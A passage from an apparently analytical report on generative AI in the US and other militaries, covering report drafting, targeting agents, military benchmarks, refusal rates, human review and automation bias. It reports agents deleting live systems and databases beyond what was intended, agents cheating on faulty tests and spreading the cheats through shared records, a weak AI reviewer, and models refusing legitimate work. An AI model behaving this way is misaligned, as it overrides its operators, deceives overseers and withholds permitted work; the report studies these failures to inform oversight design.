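Michael's favourite example of time saved is the mandatory report to Congress. He said a report that would take 200 staff hours takes five if someone loads the papers and has the AI write a draft. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each report saved 195 hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 136 full-time staff.

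DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* describes the other well-known example. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a short-handed team with a report due to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could. A week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman didn't identify the report, and the team was judging its own work. He also said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains in efficiency.

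The report may well have been better. Much government writing is laborious and repetitive, and a language model can organise it well. But if a report contains 300 factual statements, spending one minute checking each would take all five hours, leaving no time to load the papers or edit the draft. Some of the 200 hours used to be spent asking the people who run a programme for its figures, and those people could notice when a figure looked wrong.

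If an error gets through, the team is also unlikely to hear about it. Members of Congress can't test a report's claims themselves, as Cursor customers could with a second computer. Congress asks for these reports partly because it can't see inside the programmes, so it would struggle to notice an invented delivery date or an omitted delay. In April Glassman said that staff were encouraged, and even "pressurized", to use the platform while the department was losing experienced people. Those people would have been the best at checking the reports.

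### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system much closer to combat. It is one of seven projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy, and the commands covering Europe, the Pacific and Latin America are partners in it. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The main companies involved are Palantir, whose Maven software the military already uses for targeting, and Lumbra, which makes software to coordinate agents.

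The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". Nothing public contradicts this. But commanders choose among the options on the screen, and the agents have already selected which reports lead to an option. A commander can reject a bad option but has no reason to look for one that never appeared. If the agents scanned 10,000 reports a day and wrongly passed over one in a thousand, they would miss ten a day, which could include a report that a target building now shelters families.

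This risk existed before AI, because intelligence officers also filter what reaches a commander. But a commander can ask an officer what else came in that morning and get an answer from somebody who read it. Agent Network could offer something similar if it kept a list of what the agents discarded and officers regularly checked a sample. The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight but doesn't describe either.

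Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* includes a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it must fail at any task that needs more. This limit is real for a single quick answer but much weaker for an agent that can reason at length or run a separate program. It also can't be used to estimate how often Agent Network would miss a report.

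Many offices are deploying agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own. But the official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Spending one hour reviewing each of the 103,000 agents that existed in April would take about 50 people a full year. By June there were hundreds of thousands, according to CDAO, and a review is out of date once the agent's owner rewrites its instructions. Enforced limits take much less work, because an administrator can use one setting to block every agent on a platform from sending email outside the department, without knowing what any of them is for.

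### Armed forces outside the United States

Other countries have published less about staff chatbots. In 2024, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built on Meta's publicly released Llama model. Their work shows interest and some technical skill, but not that Chinese units use the chatbot.

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications so that officers could ask it about people. A false answer could make an innocent person a suspect, and that person would have no way to learn of the error or correct it.

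In 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational headquarters. The best-known British and Ukrainian projects have different aims. Britain's Asgard links sensors and weapons to speed up strikes, and Ukraine's Avengers software spots vehicles in drone video. Mistaking a tractor for a tank is a serious error, but it has little in common with a chatbot inventing a policy or an agent ignoring a freeze.

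### Civilian problems and military ones

Most of the problems reported from American military platforms would be familiar to a company's IT department. The table below lists each problem with its civilian counterpart, if one exists.

| Problem | Military example | Civilian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | The Air Force's warning to NIPRGPT users | Cursor's invented device rule |
| Access wider than the job needs | The NGC2 prototype | PocketOS's stray token |
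| Staff putting data into the wrong tool | The survey behind the Army's NIPRGPT block | Samsung engineers pasting code into ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Work lost when a service closes | NIPRGPT's three weeks' notice | Common with discontinued online services |
| More agents than anyone can review | Agents on GenAI.mil | Likely at any large company that lets staff build them |
| Harmless facts that add up to a secret | Task Force Lima's concern about classification | Partial: combined data can reveal a planned merger |
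| Separate networks for each level of secrecy | The planned move to secret and top-secret systems | Rare outside government |
| A supplier objecting to use in weapons | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | None |

Officials call the problem of harmless facts "classification by aggregation". A fuel order, a cancelled holiday and a berth reserved at a port may each be unclassified, but together they may reveal where a unit is going and when. Security staff can label each document, but they can't label every combination. The number of possible pairs among *n* documents is:

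**pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2**

A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Agents are good at combining documents, so an agent on an unclassified network could reveal a secret in a routine summary without breaking any rule it was given. The Air Force asked NIPRGPT users to consider this risk themselves, but a clerk who doesn't know about a secret deployment can't recognise that a summary reveals it.

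The dispute with Anthropic created a testing problem as well as a political one. Agents can behave very differently when their model changes, even if their instructions stay the same. A company that switches models can usually run the old and new versions side by side until it trusts the new one, but a headquarters ordered to remove a model has to finish its tests by the deadline or work with an agent it hasn't tested.

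Networks cut off from the internet could make misbehaviour harder to discover. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records of their actions. The Next Web reported on a letter against classified military work in which more than 580 Google employees argued that Google can't monitor how the Pentagon uses its AI on such networks. If an agent there gets round a restriction, the company that trained the model may never see the transcript, and the Pentagon's own staff will have to discover what happened.

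## Scarce military data and performance on military tasks

Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the models on GenAI.mil, learned mostly from public text, which includes enormous amounts of computer code but very little from inside a military headquarters. A model that writes software well may therefore be weaker at defence work, and its coding scores are a poor guide to how well it will plan an operation.

### Why skill at coding may not carry over

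*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gathered 8,119 public US defence documents, including doctrine (official guidance on how forces operate), totalling about 126 million tokens. The public source code that the research project BigCode released for training in 2024 came to about 900 billion tokens, roughly 7,000 times as much.

Manuals also describe how staff work is supposed to go, but most records of how it actually goes, such as orders, radio logs and intelligence reports, are secret or unpublished. Programmers, by contrast, often publish the faulty code, the bug report and the fix, so a model can learn from all three.

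Doctrine and equipment change, while old descriptions stay online. When the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave AI models its oral exam, ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as the current one, according to Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*

A computer can also test code automatically, so a company can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times, run every attempt and reward the ones that work. Nobody has an equivalent test for plans. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan can be fluent and consistent while leaving out something critical, so a grader may find no wrong sentence in it. Before anyone can grade a plan, experts have to list everything a good plan for that situation should contain, which is slow and expensive.

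### How one misread term spreads

The US military sorts supplies into ten numbered classes, including Class III for fuel and Class V for ammunition. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) asked Zephyr, a small general model, about keeping an advancing armoured brigade supplied with both. Zephyr misidentified Class III as "consumables" and Class V as "repair parts".

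An officer would probably spot that in a chat. But suppose an agent makes the same mistake while processing a brigade's evening report, which puts Class III at 30%:

1. The agent records that the brigade is short of consumables.
2. It requests consumables from the depot.
3. It assigns cargo trucks to carry them and releases the fuel tankers to another brigade.
4. It writes the delivery into the morning's order.

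Every step after the first follows correctly from the one before. An officer who checks the trucks against the request and the request against the recorded shortage will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, somebody has to check the brigade's original report.

Zephyr dates from 2023, and a current model almost certainly knows the ten classes of supply. But some terms have two correct meanings. Class I supplies are food and water, while Class 1 in the international labelling system for dangerous goods means explosives. The paperwork for one convoy can use both systems, and a clerk may type "class 1" for rations. A good model would usually work out the meaning from context. A form with a separate field for each system would remove the need to guess.

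### Models built for military use

Ruiz and Sell, who worked at an Army research centre, tried to fix the jargon problem by fine-tuning existing models, or training them further, on more than 4,300 public Army documents. The third version of their model, TRACLM, mostly did well against general models on four tests built from military text, with tasks such as choosing a missing word. But it scored 69.9% on 577 exam questions from West Point and Army courses, while Meta's Llama 3 8B, a general model of similar size, scored 72.9%. The exam questions are closer to what an officer would ask, so TRACLM's advantage on the other tests may partly reflect familiarity with the style of Army documents.

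Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, launched Defense Llama a month later. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the model as a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for work such as planning operations, and available only on government-controlled systems. Officials were already using it on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* describes how the company tunes and evaluates its defence models for tone and precise language, but public scores are hard to find, so outsiders can't tell how much the tuning helped.

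EdgeRunner AI makes models that run on a laptop without a network connection. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on 1.6 million records and reported that it matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their military tests. The company keeps the questions secret and published only relative error rates. With both models on their medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors on 5,000 general military questions. That could mean it got 38% wrong instead of 40%, or 3.8% instead of 4%.

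On 142 cyber questions, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5. Its developer counts this as a tie because the difference could be due to chance, but a test that small can't show that the two models are equally good.

Park and colleagues, from South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, got a less favourable result for a tuned model. Fine-tuning raised their small model's multiple-choice score from 72.0% to 86.0%, but GPT-5 scored 92.2%. GPT-5 also scored higher on written answers, with 72.3 points to the tuned model's 64.5. Its lead may be slightly inflated because the researchers used GPT-5 to choose which questions to keep. Still, the experiment suggests that tuning makes most sense where a large model can't run, such as on a laptop in a vehicle with no connection.

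### Tests of law, judgement and planning

General-purpose models do well on questions about written rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. Some questions concern weapons control status, but a correct answer doesn't show that a model would obey a weapons control order once it has tools.

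*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions instead, giving nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war 92% of the time. Three models small enough for a laptop complied 31% to 39% of the time and frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas. Compressing one of them to save memory cut its score from 31% to 7.5%. The three models are much smaller than EdgeRunner 20B and have no military tuning, so the result doesn't refute EdgeRunner's claims, but it gives buyers more reason to test any laptop model themselves.

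*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer questions by finding the evidence themselves in a folder of orders, maps and spreadsheets from a training scenario. Some of the researchers were from the Army Research Laboratory. GPT-4o answered 35 of 60 questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 13. But the researchers stopped every agent after ten steps, and Sonnet often used up its steps describing what it intended to do, so the scores partly reflect how sparingly each agent used its steps.

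GPT-4o got 15 of the 20 hardest questions right but only 8 of the 20 easiest, because agents often tried to answer the easy ones from memory without opening a file. An officer who checks only the answers to hard questions would miss the errors on easy ones.

MA-Bench, published in October 2026, covers mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone devises a course of action. Each of its ten fictional crises comes with ten to twelve documents, some of them contradictory. In one crisis, US forces must protect Cuban civilians while planning separately for possible regime change. The experts expected a brief to point out the tension between these tasks and keep them separate, since mixing them would make protecting civilians look like an invasion.

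The best of 20 models met 62% of the experts' 1,257 requirements. Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that called for inference. They were good at listing constraints but poor at anticipating what the commander would need to know next. About six in ten failures were omissions, like the missing risk assessments at the Command and General Staff College. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain report as fact.

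Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human staff write briefs for comparison, so 62% could be better or worse than officers would achieve. Expert planners who marked the same briefs also agreed only moderately.

| Test | Who wrote it | Best general model | Military-tuned model | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and Sell's exam questions | West Point and Army course staff | Llama 3 8B, 72.9% | TRACLM, 69.9% | Multiple-choice questions |
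| EdgeRunner 20B | Three sets by AI, vetted by Army officers; one by a former Army cyber expert | GPT-5, score unpublished | EdgeRunner 20B, relative errors only | Written answers |
| SALUTE | AI models; defence company staff checked a sample | GPT-5, 92.2% | Salute-LLM, 86.0% | Multiple-choice questions (also written answers) |
| ARMOR 2025 | AI models, with human checks | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, 95.4% | None tested | Multiple-choice questions |
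| WARBENCH | Researchers and military law experts | Claude Opus 4.6, 92.0% legal compliance | None tested | One recommendation per scenario |
| Mil-SCORE | Military and mapping experts | GPT-4o, 58.3% | None tested | Agent with tools, ten steps at most |
| MA-Bench | Military planning experts | Muse Spark 1.3, 62% | None tested | One written brief per scenario |

Only Mil-SCORE tests an agent with tools, and those tools only read files, so the agent can't damage anything. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists attacks on an agent's tools and memory, and performance under operational load, as things to test, but a multiple-choice exam covers neither.

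### Refusals of legitimate requests

A model can also refuse a question it could answer. Companies train models to refuse many requests about weapons and violence, which are ordinary subjects in an army. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that models seemed likely to refuse. Among general models, refusal rates ranged from 26% for DeepSeek R1 to 98% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

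EdgeRunner 20B refused 97% of the requests, the same share as the OpenAI model it was based on. Five months earlier, EdgeRunner 20B's developer had reported that the model rivalled GPT-5 on military knowledge. Fine-tuning had apparently added knowledge without reducing refusals, so a buyer has to test the two separately.

The veterans chose their questions to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer. Refusals were rare in ARMOR 2025 and ranged from 0.7% to 18.4% in WARBENCH. Refusals also depended on where the scenario was set. The commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A headquarters could test a model on one region and later find that it refuses to work on another.

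A partial answer is riskier than an open refusal, which mostly causes delay because the officer can see that there is no answer. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four of five on another, mid-sentence and without a refusal message. An agent that received such a brief might treat it as complete.

FitzGerald and colleagues also altered EdgeRunner 20B to suppress its refusals. The altered model answered many more questions but was less accurate on other military tasks, especially when they removed nearly all refusals. They recommend building military models from the start without the training that makes them refuse legitimate requests. Their company makes military models, so it would benefit from this advice. Military models should still refuse some requests, such as those for help with an unlawful strike.

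### What more data could fix

Retrieval from approved documents should prevent many jargon errors, and staff can keep it current by replacing a manual, without retraining the model. But it can't help when a model has the right document and overlooks what is in it. In MA-Bench, every model received all the documents and still missed about 42% of the requirements stated outright in one of them.

Fine-tuning needs examples, and real ones are scarce, so the developers of TRACLM, EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM used other models to turn documents into synthetic questions and answers. Park and colleagues found that training on such pairs alone raised their model's multiple-choice score from 72.0% to 80.3%, and that training on the documents first raised it to 85.1%. But synthetic questions can't supply what the documents leave out. For example, they can cover the correct format of a radio report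 without showing what operators omit under fire. And if the model writing the questions misreads a term such as Class III, the new model will be trained on that mistake.

Real logs and orders would help with this, and the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the training would take place in accredited data centres and that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. A defence official expects the training to improve accuracy on some tasks, but intelligence reports could become embedded in the model (beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*).

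Training a model on classified files would weaken an important access control. Software can stop a user without clearance from opening a secret file, but it can't reliably stop a model from repeating what it learned from the file. Retrieval avoids this problem if the software checks the user's permissions before it fetches anything. Classified records also lack an answer key, since a log shows what a unit did and what happened next, but not whether a different plan would have worked better.

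General models have meanwhile been improving without this military data. In early 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all passed the War College's oral exam without access to its course materials. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

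The exam is good evidence that general models have now learned much of the vocabulary and theory, but weaker evidence of good judgement. There were only eight examiners, all of whom knew they were grading AI, and Boyce and colleagues report that every model tended to give way when challenged. When an examiner disputed a point about planning, Claude replied at once, "Of course. You're right." A model could also give way to a colonel who is defending a bad plan.

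Even the strongest models of late 2026 left large gaps in their MA-Bench briefs, but nobody knows how large the gaps would be in briefs written by a human staff. The documents and marking lists are public, so a staff college could find out by having its students write briefs for the same ten crises.

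## Whether procedures and human checks catch agent errors

Even the best model in MA-Bench missed more than a third of what the experts wanted in a brief, but a flawed draft does no harm if somebody corrects it before anyone acts on it. Armed forces have more procedures for making such corrections than most companies do. Lemkin was working alone when Replit's agent deleted his database, and nobody at Air Canada read the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did. A brigade order is normally seen by several staff sections and a commander, and then by the units that have to carry it out.

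### The case for military procedure

Doctrine sets out what an order must contain, so a reviewer can notice a missing section without knowing what belongs in it. Such checks are useful for AI drafts because omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench. A one-page checklist could also have exposed the missing risk assessments at the Command and General Staff College.

Military pilots have used checklists since 1935, when the prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed because its crew had left the controls locked. Surgeons adopted them much later. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a World Health Organization checklist. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths across 101 Ontario hospitals after the province made surgical checklists compulsory, although the hospitals reported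 using them almost every time. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. A military headquarters that adds a box marked "AI output verified" could likewise see fewer errors or no change.

Reading an order back catches mishearing but not a grid reference that was wrong in the draft, because the receiver will repeat it accurately. A two-person rule can catch such errors, but only if both people know enough to spot them. US rules for nuclear weapons require each member of the pair to be able to recognise a wrong step by the other. Two officers who can't follow an agent's fuel calculation would not meet that standard, even if both signed it.

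Rehearsal is probably the most useful procedure for catching errors in AI-written plans. Before an operation, commanders often gather at a large map or a model of the ground, and each explains what their unit will do at each stage. If an agent's plan has two battalions crossing the same bridge at four in the morning, their commanders are likely to notice. They compare the plan with what they know about their own units, so it doesn't matter how well the agent writes.

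Reviews by several staff sections work in a similar way. The section chiefs at Fort Polk probably caught the AI's errors because each knew one part of the brigade well.

### What aircraft carriers do well

In the 1980s a group of researchers began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Many of the crew were barely out of their teens, and most would soon move to other jobs. As a jet approached, people on several radio and telephone circuits repeated and confirmed the same settings, and experienced sailors listened for anything that sounded wrong. A junior sailor who saw a problem could stop a landing.

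Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who studied aircraft carriers, described a sailor who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

A headquarters could copy some of this by letting any clerk hold up an AI-written order and by rewarding people who admit that they signed one without reading it. But a carrier's crew sees many landings a day and learns within seconds whether each one worked, while a staff officer who approves an agent's estimate of enemy strength may never find out whether it was right. Crew members also check a few numbers that several of them already know, whereas hardly anyone in a headquarters could say from memory how much fuel a brigade will need on a given day.

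### Sagan and Snook on failed checks

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the optimistic view with the history of US nuclear weapons and found many near misses. His 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* explains how extra safeguards can make an organisation less safe.

A safeguard can itself cause an accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. An agent that reviews orders could do similar harm, because it needs the power to hold an order back and may hold back a correct one.

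Sagan also warned that people check less carefully when they know others are checking. An incident in August 2007, three years after his article, fits this warning. A US bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people in turn should have inspected the missiles, but a navigator looked only at the wing that carried harmless ones. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing.

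He also worried that safeguards encourage people to take more risk. A commander who trusts the staff to catch an agent's errors may give the agent more work or shorten the time for review.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied a case in which every check failed. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of the American radar plane controlling the airspace had spoken to the helicopters. The helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for that area. The lead fighter pilot flew past and mistook them for Soviet-built Hinds, then asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, but the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

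In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributes much of this to "practical drift," in which units slowly replace written procedures with local habits that work well enough on ordinary days, while everyone else assumes they still follow the rules. The helicopters had used the wrong code for a long time without trouble. Officers required to read every AI draft could drift in the same way. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also drifted, approving all actions automatically more often as they gained experience.

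### How much a second reviewer adds

How many errors two reviewers catch together depends on whether they work independently. In a hypothetical case where each reviewer misses 20% of errors, two independent reviewers would both miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20).

Now let the second reviewer simply accept the first one's verdict half the time:

**missed by both = 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.12**

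Suppose two reviewers would each miss 20% of errors working independently, but the second copies the first one's decision half the time. Together they would miss 12% of errors, three times as many as two independent reviewers, although the paperwork would carry two signatures either way. If every later reviewer also copied the previous decision half the time, it would take eight reviewers to do as well as three independent ones.

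Even reviewers who don't copy each other can miss the same errors. Suppose that 80% of an agent's errors are so obvious that every reviewer catches them, and the other 20% are so plausible that none does. Each reviewer catches 80%, but a second reviewer adds nothing, so the pair misses 20%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss only 4%. Plausible errors are common in AI drafts, so a headquarters should expect two reviewers to miss well over 4%.

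The same arithmetic illustrates Sagan's point about relaxed effort. If having a partner makes each reviewer careless enough to catch only 55% of errors, the pair misses about 20%, no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

### Amazon's Kiro and the missing approval

The 13-hour outage linked to Kiro began in December 2025, when engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the agent change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which took down a service that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported this, citing four unnamed people. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the same report, AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it that engineer's permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's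 approval, but this one did not.

Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

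These accounts agree that the main weakness was that one employee's permissions were enough to destroy a live system. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that reviewers had not already been checking every change. A person with those permissions could also have deleted the system. But few engineers would delete a live system to fix it, so the missing approval probably mattered more with an agent doing the work.

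Peer review may also catch less than Amazon hopes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's account can't show how common this is. But Amazon's leaders had also set a target for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, and a target based on use gives developers no reason to take the time to review code.

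An armed force could easily make the same mistake with permissions. Software that enforces a two-person rule usually checks only that two accounts were used, not that two people were involved. If a major and a captain both let the same agent work through their accounts, the agent could draft a supply order as the major and approve it as the captain. To prevent this, the software has to give the agent its own account, which can't approve anything.

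### "The machine said it was okay"

The US Army War College had a different kind of failure, in which people had ample opportunity to check a plan but were slow to reject it. On 18 July 2025 it ran a wargame about the Pacific for officers on a staff course. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier experiments. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

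The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this about thirty minutes into the game, and one of them responded, "The machine said it was okay." The team delayed the necessary changes and nearly lost.

The remark came from one officer, and the team's check did find the flaw, though late. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. People also cling to a superior's first idea, and the paper doesn't report whether a team given a human colonel's plan would have changed course any sooner.

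An exercise earlier that month had a less obvious failure that may be harder to prevent. Army strategists were writing policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack, and none of them considered Taiwan. The output of Donovan, the model they were using, didn't include it either. The lead facilitator noticed, having seen other classes make the same omission since Taiwan dropped out of the news. The exercise papers hadn't mentioned Taiwan, so the strategists and the model had started from the same incomplete material. If a staff and its agent work from the same intelligence summary, neither is likely to catch what the summary leaves out.

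Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners work on a problem themselves before giving it to a model. They also argue that language models, by design, cannot do the reasoning that unprecedented situations require. One exercise with a 2024 model is far too little evidence for that claim, but their recommendation is sensible even if models keep improving.

### Experiments on automation bias

The officer's remark is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets for it in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then got advice, sometimes wrong, that was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst,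 and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) experiment with 9,000 adults.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time (20 of 516) and the public 9.0% of the time (143 of 1,592). These percentages are low partly because about half of the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

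Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is poor evidence that cadets distrust AI, because they counted anyone who kept their answer as rejecting the advice, and this seems to include people who had been right from the start.

The cadets may have done better because of their training, as the researchers suggest. They had also been much better at the task during practice, getting 77% of answers right against 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would give. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences could remain, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were students aged about 23, not experienced officers. Most importantly, they answered before seeing the AI's answer and could check its advice against a picture, while the wargame team started with the machine's plan and had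 no such picture.

Other military evidence suggests that people trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

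This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine. But reluctance to defer doesn't show that they can catch errors, because a person who distrusts all of a machine's advice will also reject the good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Shereshevsky also cautions that the Israeli work is a single study. People may be more careful when researchers are watching than they would be weeks into a war.

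Civilians have done much worse at a similar task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024), participants had to tell enemies from civilians in images that flashed past too quickly to check. When a robot disagreed with them at random, they changed their minds in most cases. Staff officers have more time, but one who can't open the source behind an AI summary is in much the same position.

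Asking officers how much they trust AI doesn't establish whether they would catch its errors. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at two US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more if it was precise and a human kept some control. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." After dozens of correct summaries in a day, that officer might still approve the next one without reading it.

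A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People also miss targets more often when they are rare, even without a machine's advice. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did.

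A more accurate agent can improve orders less than expected if staff check its work less carefully. In an invented example, an agent gets 5% of its statements wrong and staff catch 90% of the errors, so 0.5% of all statements are wrong and get through. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but the staff relax and catch 60% of the errors, so 0.4% get through. An 80% drop in the agent's errors therefore reduces the errors in the orders by only 20%.

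### Agents that check other agents

Software doesn't get bored, so an armed force might have a second agent check the first. At Anthropic's office shop, an agent called Seymour Cash approved most of the requests it was supposed to control. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

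Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions banned code written just to pass the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated.

In one experiment, Vaid added a reviewer that ran on the same model as the agents. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record with its label, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway. A buyer who measured only the catch rate would have scored the reviewer at over 99% and missed the rise in the error rate among the agents that saw the rejected work.

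The result also suggests that agents can check others built on the same model, at least when the error is blatant, as it was here. A plausible mistake about an enemy's intentions would be much harder to catch.

Warnings helped if they came before a cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Something similar could happen if several battalions' agents filled in readiness reports from a shared folder. If one agent counted trucks as repaired once the parts had arrived, and the reporting software accepted this, the others might do the same before anyone corrected the first report.

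Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than its OpenAI rival. The effect of having seen a cheat almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. All the tasks were programming problems, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages can't be applied to staff work. Still, a headquarters could easily remove rejected drafts from the folders its agents read, and Vaid suggests testing whether this stops cheating from spreading.

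### Fewer people and more drafts

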